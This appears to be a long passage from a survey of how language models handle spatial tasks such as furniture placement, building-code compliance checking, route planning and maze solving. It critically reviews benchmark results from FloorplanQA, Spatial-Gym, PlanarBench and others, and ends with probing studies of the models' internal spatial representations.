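Placement questions are easier to guess than distances, so similar scores on synthetic rooms don't show that the two tasks are equally hard. Half of the placement questions have the answer "yes", so random guessing would score about 50%, whereas a guessed distance would rarely be within 2% of the correct one. Devstral Small's placement score of 54.5% on human-authored plans is barely better than chance.

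GPT-5 failed in different ways on placement and repositioning. It ran out of tokens on 27% of the placement questions about human-authored plans, presumably because it was still searching, and got 96% of the rest right. On repositioning, it finished 98% of its answers but got about half of them wrong. Rodionov and colleagues found that models often replaced an irregular shape with the box around it, which changes the distance at which two objects touch. This error often leaves a yes-or-no answer unchanged but makes a measurement wrong.

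They also swapped the names of objects without changing the geometry, so a question about moving the chair became one about moving the "bed". The swap should make no difference to a model that works from coordinates. Repositioning accuracy on the human-authored plans fell from 60.5% to 40% for gpt-oss-120b, from 40% to 28% for gpt-oss-20b, and from 39% to 37% for Qwen3-235B. Rodionov and colleagues suggest that models rely partly on what the words mean. That is plausible for gpt-oss-120b, but the evidence for the other two is weak, because asking about different objects in the same plans raised each of their scores by 10 points. The new names could also mislead a model that makes sensible assumptions about objects. For example, a model that assumes furniture can slide over a rug will make mistakes when a wardrobe is called a rug.

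### The Spatial Competence Benchmark

FloorplanQA never asks a model to produce a layout. The broadest test that does is *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, 2026), which has 22 tasks with 285 subtasks. Nearly all of them require an answer that a program can check or simulate, such as a list of coordinates. The tasks fall into three groups.

| Group | Subtasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
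|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring structure from rules | 75 | 49.3% | 81.3% | 74.7% |
| Constructing an object | 171 | 30.2% | 51.4% | 51.9% |
| Planning a sequence of actions | 39 | 27.5% | 39.0% | 50.0% |
| All | 285 | 34.9% | 57.6% | 57.6% |

These are scores without tools. Access to code and web search raised the overall figures by 3 to 9 points.

One of the inference tasks asks for two line segments that cut a square into specified polygons. One of the construction tasks combines placement with visibility by asking a model to position 4 to 200 people behind a building so that none overlap and a sniper at a fixed point can see none of them. GPT-5.2 scored 100% on this task, Gemini 3 Pro 67% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50%. A common mistake was to work out correct positions for two people and then repeat the pattern without checking that everyone stayed hidden.

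All three models found construction much harder than inference. The further drop to planning is less convincing, because the planning group has only four tasks and they have little in common:

- In the fluid task, the model adds and removes rock so that rain collects in lakes of a required shape. No solution needs more than twelve operations, and GPT-5.2 scored 100%.
- In Hyper-Snake, the model steers a snake through a grid with up to ten dimensions without crossing its own path. GPT-5.2 scored 58%. Averaged over all the runs, scores were nearly perfect in two dimensions and very poor from seven upwards.
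- In the maze task, the model designs a maze on uneven ground with exactly one solution, which includes a minimum number of jumps. GPT-5.2 scored 17%.
- In terrain levelling, the model chooses where to set off explosives so that the falling rock leaves a large flat area. All three models scored zero.

The last task depends on how rubble rolls downhill, which a physics engine simulates and the model has to estimate. A model that refuses to discuss explosives also scores zero. Without this task, GPT-5.2's planning score would be 65%, well above its construction score. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that construction is harder than inference, but weak evidence that planning is harder than construction.

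Vira and Harris also had another model, a version of GPT-5.2, read every answer that scored below 0.6 and give it one of five labels. The most common label for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (68% of its failures) and for Gemini 3 Pro was "Local-Only", which means that the parts of the answer make sense but the whole breaks a constraint. In one case, a model reasoned correctly about how many regions two segments would create and placed the segments validly on the boundary, but one region had four sides when the task required five. GPT-5.2 instead declined the task or returned something empty in 68% of its failures.

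The labels are better at describing what is wrong with an answer than at explaining why the model got it wrong. In one task, where the model must triangulate a set of points, the judge is instructed to label any answer with many wrong triangles "Local-Only", regardless of the reasoning behind it. An answer can get this label because the model lost track of the overall triangulation or because it made many small mistakes.

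### PlanarBench and the number of constraints

*PlanarBench* (Nikitin and Kravchenko, 2026) tested the effect of the number of constraints more directly. A model receives a list of connections, such as A–B, A–C and B–C, and has to draw the points and lines in text characters without any lines crossing. Each connection, or edge, is one constraint. The study tested 91 model configurations, released between December 2023 and December 2025, on 199 graphs with two to seven points.

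The average score on a graph fell steeply as the number of edges rose (r = −0.85) but was much less closely related to the number of points (r = −0.47). Part of this difference arises because 170 of the 199 graphs have six or seven points, but the correlation with edges was still −0.80 after controlling for points. The length of the response made no noticeable difference. Scores also varied widely between models, partly with their size. GPT-5.2 Pro did best, with 159.5 out of 199.

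Nikitin and Kravchenko point out that independent errors could produce a decline like this, even if the edges don't interfere with each other. We can use their averages to check how much of the decline this would explain. The only graph with one edge had an average score of 92%, so independent errors would give a score of 0.92ᵐ for a graph with m edges.

| Edges | Average score | 0.92ᵐ |
|---|---|---|
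| 1 | 92% | 92% |
| 3 | 74% | 78% |
| 5 | 46% | 66% |
| 7 | 27% | 56% |
| 9 | 8% | 47% |
| 11 | 2% | 40% |

The scores fall much faster than a constant error rate would predict. Mixing strong and weak models can't explain this, since it would make the average fall more slowly. So each edge gets harder to draw as more are added. This fits the idea that an early choice about where to put a point can block a later line. But drawing with text characters may also contribute, because they allow only horizontal, vertical and diagonal strokes, which makes some simple graphs awkward to draw. Nikitin and Kravchenko gave partial credit for bent lines to reduce this problem.

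### Where models are already near the ceiling

In June 2026, Snap, the company behind Snapchat, published results that look much better. *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* tests sixteen models on 80 questions about 3D scenes, of a kind relevant to augmented-reality glasses and games. GPT-5.5 answered 93.8% correctly. In the constraint satisfaction category, nine of the models made no mistakes and another six were within one question of a perfect score.

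The same models did badly on questions about signed directions. All sixteen failed one that asked for the direction of a step to the left and another about the signed angle to a target. On a floor plan, if someone faces along (a, b), their left is (−b, a) and their right is (b, −a). A person at the example room's door who faces north, along (0, 1), has west, (−1, 0), on their left. In three dimensions the usual method is a cross product, which points the opposite way if its two inputs are swapped. Most models put the inputs in the wrong order. FloorplanQA can't detect this mistake because it asks only for the size of an angle, so a window 9° to the left and a window 9° to the right have the same answer.

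For this category, Snap required the solution as a sequence of operations in a set format, and models often failed because they left out a required step or the final answer marker. When all sixteen models fail a question, the failure may be due as much to the format or the stated convention as to the geometry, so these results don't show that no model knows left from right. Longer reasoning did not improve results in Snap's earlier runs.

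The other weakness was repairing layouts. In one question, the model had to fix a scene where some user interface panels were hidden or overlapping, moving only what had to move. Five of six models failed. Most came close, but put a panel at the wrong depth or moved one object too many. A similar task in the example room would be to fix a chest that sticks out 10 cm into the door's zone. The correct answer is to slide the chest 10 cm west. Moving the table as well would still give a layout that passes every check, but it would be wrong because the table didn't have to move.

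### What separates the easy tests from the hard ones

Scores are near perfect on Snap's constraint questions and near zero on PlanarBench's densest graphs. The difference could be due to the number of constraints, the size of the scene or the form of the answer. It could also be due to the models, since Snap includes several newer than any in the other tests.

Of the factors that make a layout task harder, the number of constraints has the best evidence. PlanarBench shows the effect across 199 graphs. A construction task by Vira and Harris also shows it, and partly separates it from the effect of problem size. The model has to lay one-metre pipes in a closed loop inside a square, in 40 versions that grow from 3 pipes to 420. Versions 10 to 20 have most of the extra rules, such as a fixed number of crossings or a limit on how sharply the loop can turn. Average scores dipped in those versions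 and recovered before falling again in the largest ones. Extra rules and larger size both make the task harder, but a small problem with many rules can be harder than a bigger one with few.

The evidence on scene size is less clear. Snap reports that models become less reliable when the prompt contains a large scene file, but the questions with large files are also the ones that ask for edits and constructions. In FloorplanQA, scores on the more detailed human-authored plans were lower than on the synthetic rooms by 33 points for repositioning but only 8 for placement, so the effect of a bigger scene depends heavily on the question.

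The form of the answer probably explains much of that difference. A model can make a mistake in its reasoning and still get a yes-or-no question right, but a mistake will often make a measurement wrong, and a list of coordinates fails if any one of them breaks a rule. Nobody has used these benchmarks to test whether models can check, repair and construct layouts for the same rooms under the same rules. Until someone does, a high score for "constraints" is weak evidence that a model can arrange a room. The signed-direction questions don't fit this explanation, because they involve a tiny scene and a single short answer, and depend on getting a convention right.

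### Checking buildings against regulations

The most obvious use of constraint checking is in enforcing building regulations. Architects store designs as building information models, files that list every door, wall and stair with its geometry and properties. Reviewers compare these with thousands of rules, mostly by hand. In most recent systems, a language model reads the rule and writes a program to measure the building, rather than judging the geometry itself.

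In *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling*, Madireddy, Kim and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn regulations into Python scripts. The scripts ran inside Revit, a widely used design program, and flagged problems such as rooms with the wrong dimensions. The team tested the method on a house and an office building, which is enough to show that it can work but not to measure how often it goes wrong.

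In *ARCHER* (2026), Anand, Tan and colleagues at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority measured this for ten requirements from real codes of practice. For each requirement, experts wrote out the logic in plain language and labelled the relevant parts of two building models, one for developing the program and one for testing it. The test set has 270 labelled elements. The score is the number of elements on which the program and the experts agree, divided by the number that either labelled. If the experts label ten doors, and the program judges nine correctly, misses the tenth and adds one that the rule doesn't cover, it scores 9/11, or 82%.

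Four language models scored 47% on average when they wrote the program from the requirement alone. The best arrangement scored 85%, using one agent to plan, one to write the code and one to test it on the labelled development building, for up to 30 rounds. With this arrangement, DeepSeek-v4-flash reached 95%, about 2 points behind GPT-5.5, while gpt-oss-120b scored only about half as much as GPT-5.5. Feedback alone was not enough, since gpt-oss-120b fell from 48% to 17% when a single agent received the same test results.

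These figures are probably optimistic for two reasons. The experts had already resolved the ambiguities in the regulations, which is often the hardest part. Anand and colleagues are also inconsistent about which program they scored. Their algorithm takes the last one written, but their results section refers to the best-scoring one, and their formula selects it by its score on the test building. If they did select it by that score, the arrangement that writes the most versions has an advantage.

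Fire codes add another difficulty, because one rule often depends on several others. To check the width of an exit door, a reviewer must find out what the building is for, look up how much floor area the code allows per person for that use, divide the building's floor area by that figure to get the number of people, and then look up the required width. An error at any step can make the verdict wrong. Xiao, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Geometry-Intensive Compliance Checking in BIM*, built a system in which language-model agents follow these chains and use software tools to retrieve dimensions from the building file. It answered 84.3% of 679 expert-verified questions correctly, an improvement of 8.6% over a single agent with tools. The system works mainly with dimensions and relationships already defined in the file, so its score mostly reflects how well it finds the right rules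 and numbers, and less how well it reasons about geometry.

Programs written by language models can be wrong as well. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) therefore runs many such checkers on the same layout and gives the problems each one reports a reliability score. *WorldEdge* (2026) instead has a language model draft the room and a conventional program enforce fixed rules, which require 0.6 m of free space in front of furniture with doors or drawers and a one-metre zone inside each door. When something breaks a rule, the program searches for new positions, first for the objects involved and then for a growing set of their neighbours.

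All of this requires structured data about the building, but many plans exist only as drawings, which a model has to read first. Zhang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Facility Enumeration for Building Compliance Checking*, combined a door detector with GPT-5 to count facilities such as toilets and exits, where a single miscount makes the verdict wrong. Gautam, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks*, propose a fuller system for apartment blocks, which is so far only a design. Vision software would extract the layout, a language model would write the rules and a separate engine would apply them. They hope to automate a manual study that scored 172 buildings, with 10,553 dwellings, on 122 measures.

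## Finding a route

A route question gives a start, a goal and a clearance, and asks for the shortest path that keeps that distance from everything in the way. With O for the occupied floor and c for the clearance, as before, the answer is the shortest curve from start to goal for which

every point of the curve lies inside the room and at least c away from O.

A route must be the shortest unbroken chain of free spots, whereas a placement question requires finding only one free spot.

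### Computing the shortest route

Suppose someone in the example room stands at (2.0, 1.0), south of the table, and wants to get to (2.0, 5.6), behind the sofa. The straight line is 4.6 m long but runs through both pieces of furniture. If touching the furniture is allowed, the shortest route goes to the table's south-east corner at (2.8, 2.0), north to the sofa's north-east corner at (2.8, 5.0), and then to the goal. Its length is

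√(0.8² + 1.0²) + 3.0 + √(0.8² + 0.6²) ≈ 5.28 m.

Growing the obstacles, as in the clearance check for furniture, lets software treat the walker as a point. With 15 cm and square corners, the table becomes a box from (1.05, 1.85) to (2.95, 3.35) and the sofa a box from (0.15, 3.85) to (2.95, 5.15). The route now bends at (2.95, 1.85) and (2.95, 5.15), so its length is

√(0.95² + 0.85²) + 3.3 + √(0.95² + 0.45²) ≈ 5.63 m.

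Square corners are slightly too strict, because the corner of a grown box is 21 cm from the furniture. With rounded corners, the route is 5.54 m.

The corner method is convenient by hand. Rodionov and colleagues instead lay a grid over the remaining floor and run A*, the search algorithm behind their answer key for routes. For each grid point it reaches, A* computes

f = g + h,

where g is the length of the best route found so far from the start to that point, and h is the straight-line distance from there to the goal. It always continues from the point with the smallest f. On a 5 cm grid with steps in eight directions, the point (2.0, 1.85), right below the grown table, has f = 0.85 + 3.75 = 4.60. The corner at (2.95, 1.85) has f = 1.30 + 3.87 = 5.17. The search therefore heads straight for the table first, finds the way blocked and spreads sideways until it gets around the corner.

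Because h never overestimates the remaining distance, the route A* returns is the shortest on the grid. In this example it would be 5.74 m, slightly more than 5.63 m, because a path on the grid can only turn in steps of 45 degrees.

### Valid routes and shortest routes

*FloorplanQA* scores each route once for keeping the 15 cm clearance and once for staying within a Fréchet distance of 0.6 m of the reference route. Written as a formula, the shortest leash between a person on route P and a dog on route Q is

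d(P, Q) = min over all ways of walking both routes of the largest gap |P(t) − Q(t)| at any time t,

where neither walker may go backwards. The table compares four routes through the example room, with the 5.63 m route as the reference.

| Route | Length | Keeps 15 cm? | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| East of the furniture, as close as allowed | 5.63 m | Yes | 0 |
| East of the furniture, 45 cm further out | 6.41 m | Yes | 0.45 m |
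| West of the table, then between table and sofa | 7.09 m | Yes | at least 1.9 m |
| Straight through the furniture's east end, at x = 2.6 | 5.09 m | No | 0.35 m |

Neither score tests whether a route is the shortest. The 6.41 m route passes both tests although it is 14% too long. The last route passes the closeness test although nobody could walk it. Devstral Small seems to have produced such routes, since it came close to the reference in 36% of kitchens but gave a valid route in only 34%. The closeness test can also be unfair when an obstacle stands exactly in the middle, because the two ways around it are equally short but A* returns only one, and a model that picks the other fails.

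A clearance of 15 cm on each side is small for a person, since it allows routes through passages only 30 cm wide, which most people would have to take sideways. Rodionov and colleagues chose it because doubling it to 30 cm would rule out too many routes in small kitchens.

### Routes through furnished rooms

The table shows results for eight of the fifteen models. The synthetic columns give the range across kitchens, living rooms and bedrooms. Truncated answers count as wrong in every column except the last.

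| Model | Valid: synthetic | Valid: human-authored | Close to reference: synthetic | Close to reference: human-authored | Valid: synthetic, finished only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 58–66% | 33.5% | 40.5–55.5% | 26.5% | 58–67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51–62% | 25% | 42–57% | 22.5% | 51–62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48–59% | 28.5% | 23–45% | 15.5% | 49–59% |
| GPT-5 | 21–65% | 28.5% | 12–56% | 22.5% | 55–65% |
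| GPT-5 mini | 52–54% | 16.5% | 47.5–50.5% | 12% | 63–68% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44–45% | 26% | 35–44% | 20% | 72–81% |
| Devstral Small | 30–34% | 10.5% | 15.5–36% | 11.5% | 33–37% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 14–17% | 1% | 14–16% | 1% | 88–95.5% |

The result for gpt-oss-120b is the easiest to interpret because the model finished nearly all of its answers. About three in eight of its routes through synthetic rooms hit something or came too close, as did two in three on the human-authored plans. GPT-5's low score of 21% comes from living rooms, where it ran out of tokens on 62% of questions. It ran out on under 1% of the other rooms, including the more complicated human-authored ones, so the problem may be due to how that batch was run.

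Qwen3-30B Thinking ran out of tokens on more than 80% of the synthetic rooms, but about 90% of the answers it finished were correct. Some of that accuracy probably comes from its finishing mostly easy rooms. Even so, the second column may not show the limit of what models from 2025 could do.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 gave valid routes about equally often, but Claude's were much less likely to follow the reference route. In living rooms, 53% of Claude's routes were valid and 25% were close to the reference, so at least 28% were valid but went a different way. This difference hardly matters for a person crossing a room, but it matters more for a robot that makes the same trip many times a day.

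The typical errors involve overlaps and narrow gaps. When obstacles grow by 15 cm, some of them merge and close off passages that looked open. Rodionov and colleagues found that models often drew paths through obstacles or reported that no path existed when there was one. In their example, gpt-oss-120b drew a path from a television to an armchair that went through another armchair. They don't report how common each error was. They also don't report how often a straight line would have been correct, so it is hard to know how many of the valid routes required any searching.

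Arithmetic is probably not the main problem. When Rodionov and colleagues let GPT-4.1 run Python code, its accuracy on distances and angles rose by about 40 percentage points, but the share of valid routes on the human-authored plans fell from 25% to 12.5%.

### Moving with feedback

In the tests described so far, the model had to write out the whole route before anyone checked it. Taking a step, looking around and changing course, as a robot or a person can, is a different skill. An early comparison, *Can Large Language Models Be Good Path Planners?* (Aghzal, Plaku and Yao, 2023), shows how much feedback can help. The researchers asked GPT-4 to cross 6-by-6 grids with one to five obstacles, using several kinds of prompt.

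| Prompt | Reached the goal | Reached it by a shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen worked examples | 54% | 54% |
| Write down the new position after each move | 76% | 76% |
| Reason about directions first | 79% | 79% |
| Move, get feedback and replan | 96% | 87% |

The feedback told GPT-4 its location when an obstacle was one step ahead, and told it when it had reached the goal. With feedback, GPT-4 never hit an obstacle, but it took a longer route than necessary on 9% of the tasks. When it succeeded without feedback, it always took the shortest route. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 planned only a few steps ahead and relied on corrections. A model can therefore have a high success rate with feedback even if it plans poorly.

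### Spatial-Gym

Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues published a harder test of this kind, Spatial-Gym, in *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (April 2026). It has 500 puzzles in the style of the video game *The Witness*. The player draws a line from a start to an exit along the edges of the cells in a grid, which is two to six cells on each side. The line can't cross itself and must obey the symbols in the grid. For example, it must pass through every dot, avoid gaps, separate stones of different colours and touch a cell with two triangles on exactly two sides.

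Each model tried the puzzles in three ways. In the one-shot version, it wrote the complete path. In the step-by-step version, it saw the grid, its position and a list of legal moves, and picked one move at a time until it reached the exit or got stuck. The third version was the same as the second but also let the model undo moves. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | One-shot | Step by step | With undo |
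|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.6% | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 16.2% | 11.4% | 9.6% |
| Nemotron 49B | 11.4% | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.2% | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| R1 Distill 32B | 3.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Magistral Small | 1.6% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.8% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.4% | 2.7% | 3.8% |

People solved 98%, 82 points more than gpt-oss-120b in the step-by-step version. This gap does not measure the current state of the art, because all eight models have open weights and at most about 120 billion parameters, and none was among the leading models of 2026.

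In Spatial-Gym, a program that picked legal moves at random reached the exit in 31% of puzzles and solved 2.4%. A* always reached the exit by the shortest path but solved only 6.4%, because it ignored the symbols. The hard part is therefore choosing a path that satisfies the rules, so a low score is little evidence of whether a model can find a route around furniture.

The models had some trouble with plain navigation, though. Working step by step, gpt-oss-120b reached the exit in 85% of puzzles, even though every move on its list was legal. In nearly all the rest, it must have trapped itself with its own line. It had more trouble obeying the rules, breaking at least one in about four out of five of the puzzles where it reached the exit.

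Choosing moves one at a time from a list of legal ones helped most of the weaker models and hurt the two strongest. The list helped because it prevents badly formatted paths and paths that break the basic rules of movement, which caused more than half of the failures when models gave the whole path at once. The reason the strongest models did worse is less clear. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that choosing one move draws attention away from the overall plan. They add that the strongest models may have seen similar puzzles in training and done worse when the format changed.

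A transcript in the paper supports the first explanation. gpt-oss-120b solved a puzzle in five moves, but it worked out the layout again at every step, including which coordinate came first. At the second step, it wrongly guessed that its line had started in the corner. A model that reconstructs its plan before each move has many chances to lose it. But one transcript can't show how often this happens.

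With the undo option, gpt-oss-120b reached the exit in 94% of puzzles instead of 85%, but solved fewer of them. Kaesberg and colleagues found that models used the option to shorten their lines instead of trying other routes, and a short line often misses the detours that the symbols require. They argue that this moves every model's score towards the 6.4% that A* scored. The results for gpt-oss-120b and most of the weak models fit that explanation, but Nemotron stayed at 11%.

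Harder puzzles need longer lines, but the models' lines barely got longer. People adapted much more in the earlier study that supplied the puzzles, spending up to 13 times as long on hard puzzles as on easy ones.

Acting step by step is harder still when the model can see only part of the map. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026), models saw a window of 5 by 5 cells around their position. Many repeated the same loop of moves for tens of steps, and sometimes for more than a hundred. Only gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini almost never ran into obstacles on the way to a goal. On the hardest map, many models missed the shortest route because they went straight up the middle. This may not be a planning error, since the middle looked like the best way from the cells they could see.

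### The format and size of the map

FloorplanQA gives exact coordinates, but many other tests draw the map in text characters. The choice of format can change the result as much as the choice of model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave four models mazes in two formats. One was an adjacency list, which names every pair of connected cells, such as (0,0) and (0,1). The other was a character grid, which marks walls with # and open cells with a dot. The table shows the models' accuracy on 50 mazes of each size when they were prompted to reason step by step.

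| Model | 5×5 list | 5×5 grid | 7×7 list | 7×7 grid | 9×9 list | 9×9 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 34% | 80% | 16% | 42% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% | 60% | 8% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 40% | 14% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30% | 32% | 24% | 16% | 8% | 12% |

Three of the models did far better with lists than with grids, and GPT-5 mini did about equally badly with both. A list simplifies the search because it includes the legal moves. But lists helped only when the model was told to write out its reasoning. Without that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 8% of the smallest mazes from lists and 34% from grids.

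Li and colleagues conclude that the models have no robust internal picture of space, since a model with one should do equally well in either format. This conclusion is hard to accept as it stands because an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference path exactly, even though the mazes contain loops and often have several possible routes.

The grid scores are also suspiciously uniform. On 7×7 grids, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each scored between 14% and 16% with all three kinds of prompt. Possibly only about 15% of the mazes had a reference path that a good answer would match. The grid printed to illustrate the format can't be solved because walls surround the exit, but it may have been made up for the illustration. The gap between formats is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

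Other results show that strong models can handle character grids. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw a route on a text map and list its coordinates, and accepted any valid route. GPT-5 succeeded in all 100 attempts on each of three maps. GPT-4o succeeded in 80% of attempts on the easy map and none on the other two. Each difficulty level used a single map, so the percentages measure how consistently a model solves that map, not how many maps it can solve. An attempt also failed if the model copied the map incorrectly, which partly explains why Llama-3-8B never succeeded.

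Newer models do well even when the maze is given as an image. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 96% of mazes at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79%. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 solved 15%, so most of its success depended on reasoning before it answered.

Grid size also affects accuracy. In *Stuck in the Matrix*, Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two settings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on square grids of text characters, up to 300 by 300. Accuracy fell by an average of 43 percentage points between the smallest and largest grids. The task closest to route finding was sliding an X in a given direction until it hit a wall or the edge.

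| Model | One slide: five smallest grids | One slide: five largest grids | Six slides: five smallest grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 92% | 2% | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 88% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 8% | 16% |

Sliding requires no search. The model only has to find the X, look along a row or column and stop in time. The grids in this task were up to 75 cells wide. Each model had only ten attempts per setting, so small differences mean little, but the drop on large grids is clear.

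### One weakness or several

A model could give a wrong route because it misreads the map, loses track of the current position, searches badly or ignores an obstacle. The evidence points to several weaknesses behind these errors rather than one. If there were only one, a change that fixed one kind of error should fix the rest, and a model that was good at avoiding one kind should be good at avoiding the others.

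Misreading explains much of the effect of grid size. When Bai and colleagues asked which quarter of a grid contained an X, models usually named the correct quarter for the position they had assigned to the X, but that position was wrong. Removing the spaces between the grid's dots improved accuracy, apparently because the models' tokenizers then merged long runs of dots into single tokens, leaving fewer tokens to count. The geometry hadn't changed, so the original difficulty was at least partly in reading the grid. That difficulty should matter much less in FloorplanQA, where the model can copy each position from the prompt.

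Losing track of position is a separate problem from misreading a grid. Aghzal and colleagues gave GPT-4 obstacle locations in words instead of a grid, and its success rate rose from 54% to 76% when it wrote down its new position after each move. The effect may have been weaker in the sliding task, where asking for intermediate positions gave no significant improvement.

Having to search for a route makes the task harder. Ithivatana and Bennett (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Reasoning Using LLMs*, used a simulated warehouse to compare following given directions with planning a shortest route. GPT-5 mini followed short and medium-length directions accurately and did worse on long ones, but its accuracy fell much more sharply when it had to plan. It was also more reliable with coloured walls as landmarks than with compass directions. Stronger models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, still had difficulty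 pushing pallets in a set order, where one badly placed pallet can block the next.

Obstacles are the least clear case. Li and colleagues found that the most common failure in their mazes was to head towards the exit as if the walls weren't there. The model may have failed to detect the walls, or it may have detected them but failed to find a way around.

FloorplanQA's visibility task partly tests whether models give invalid routes because they fail to detect obstacles, since it asks which objects a straight line crosses and a route is a series of straight lines. If this were the main problem, models that did well on visibility should also give many more valid routes. GPT-5 mini listed the objects on a line correctly in 96% to 98% of synthetic rooms and Claude Sonnet 4 in only 53% to 63%, yet they gave valid routes about equally often. Truncation lowered GPT-5 mini's route score somewhat,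 but even among finished answers it led by only about 12 points.

Devstral Small is an even clearer case, since it got the visibility list right in at most 19% of rooms but gave a valid route in about a third. Some of those routes may have been straight lines across open floor, which need no obstacle test. The visibility task also requires a complete list, whereas a route can stay well away from objects whose exact edges the model has wrong. But a model can be very good at testing whether an object blocks a line and still fail to find a route, so choosing the turning points and handling the clearance are likely sources of error.

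A model can also find a correct route to the wrong destination. Han and colleagues described a fire in a building and asked which of four directions to take. In the easy version, all five models chose the exit every time. The hard version added that important thesis materials were elsewhere in the building. Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose the exit in 67% of 100 attempts, the thesis materials in 32%, and once a server room that was not in the scenario. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose the exit every time, as did GPT-5.

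Han and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models are not always safer. That is a fair warning for anyone replacing a model in an emergency system, but the test used one prompt, repeated 100 times, and required no geometry. The model had to decide that getting out mattered more than saving the documents. The text maps in the same study did require a route, and on the two harder maps the newer Gemini succeeded in 93% and 73% of attempts, while its predecessor never succeeded.

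## What models represent about space, and what they can compute

A common explanation for these errors is that language models lack a usable internal map. Li and colleagues drew this conclusion from their mazes. Rodionov and colleagues suggest that the main problem in planning is how models represent space, because reasoning models were only modestly better at planning. The explanation covers both what a model represents about a layout after reading it and what the model can compute from that representation, which are separate questions.

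### How to look for a map inside a network

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. In Qwen2.5-7B, each list has 3,584 numbers. An internal spatial representation is a pattern in these activations that tracks where things are and that the model uses when it answers.

Researchers look for such patterns with probes, which are simple classifiers or formulas trained on the activations. To find out whether a model has registered the position of a sofa, they would collect its activations for many rooms and fit

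p̂ = W h + b,

where h is the activations, p̂ the predicted position, and W and b the numbers to be fitted. For the example room, the probe should return (1.55, 4.5), the middle of the sofa. The usual score over a set of test rooms is

R² = 1 − Σ|p − p̂|² / Σ|p − p̄|²,

where p is the true position and p̄ the average one. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0.

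A probe's high accuracy can be misleading if the text already states the answer. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), probes on Llama-3.2-3B identified the relation in sentences such as "the watch is to the right of the radio" with high accuracy in most layers, but a probe could do this by detecting the word "right".

A low score can mislead too, because a linear probe misses information stored in a more complicated form. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to reconstruct grid maps from the activations of an agent moving around them. Linear probes were 39.1% accurate, and small neural networks did better. The reconstructed maps placed the agent and its goal within about two cells of their true positions, even on 15-by-15 grids, but showed walls less reliably.

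A probe can accurately decode information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers intervene on the activations. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as "move left" and "move right", and copy activations from one run into the other. If the answer changes to match the copied activations, the model was using them. A simpler test, which needs no access to the network, is to rename the objects without changing the geometry.

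### Probing three spatial tasks

In March 2026, An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, applied probes and interventions to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, in English, Chinese and Arabic. They used three tasks:

- **Relations:** The model reads facts such as "D is behind C" and "B is left of A", and says where one object is relative to another that no single fact connects it to.
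- **Headings:** The model is told which way it is facing, reads a list of up to ten turns, and gives the final direction.
- **Coordinates:** The model starts at (0, 0, 0), reads a list of moves, reflections and other operations, and gives the final position.

Every question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model had to answer immediately with one letter. The table shows the English results for the versions trained to follow instructions.

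| Task | Qwen accuracy | Llama accuracy | Qwen probe R² | Llama probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 49% | 4% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Headings | 28% | 2% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Coordinates | 62% | 2% | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Both networks therefore contain some information about relations and positions, but it is imprecise. With an R² of 0.40, the probe's typical error is only about 23% smaller than the error from always guessing the average position. One passage of the paper gives Qwen's coordinate score as 0.25 instead of 0.40.

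The probes found no trace of headings, and Qwen's answers about them were close to chance. To answer correctly, Qwen would have to add up all the turns and discard full circles before producing any tokens. The task is much easier for a model that can write down its heading after each turn, so this result may not apply to models that reason in text.

Patching gives the best evidence that Qwen uses what the probes detect. When An and colleagues replaced activations in Qwen's middle layers with those from a prompt that differed in one operation, its answers shifted towards that prompt's final position. Patching the last layers had little effect.

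They also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Removing the most important spatial features reduced accuracy by 14.5% on coordinates and 29% on headings, while removing other features made almost no difference. The headings figure is hard to interpret because Qwen never scored above 28% on that task, where guessing would score 25%. It can't have lost 29 percentage points, and a relative loss of 29% would only take it from about 28% to 20%.

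An and colleagues conclude that the models' spatial representations are short-lived, fragmented and poorly connected to their answers. There are other explanations for each part of this:

- The representations look short-lived because probe scores fall sharply in the last layers. But those layers only have to produce a letter, so they have no need to keep the coordinates.
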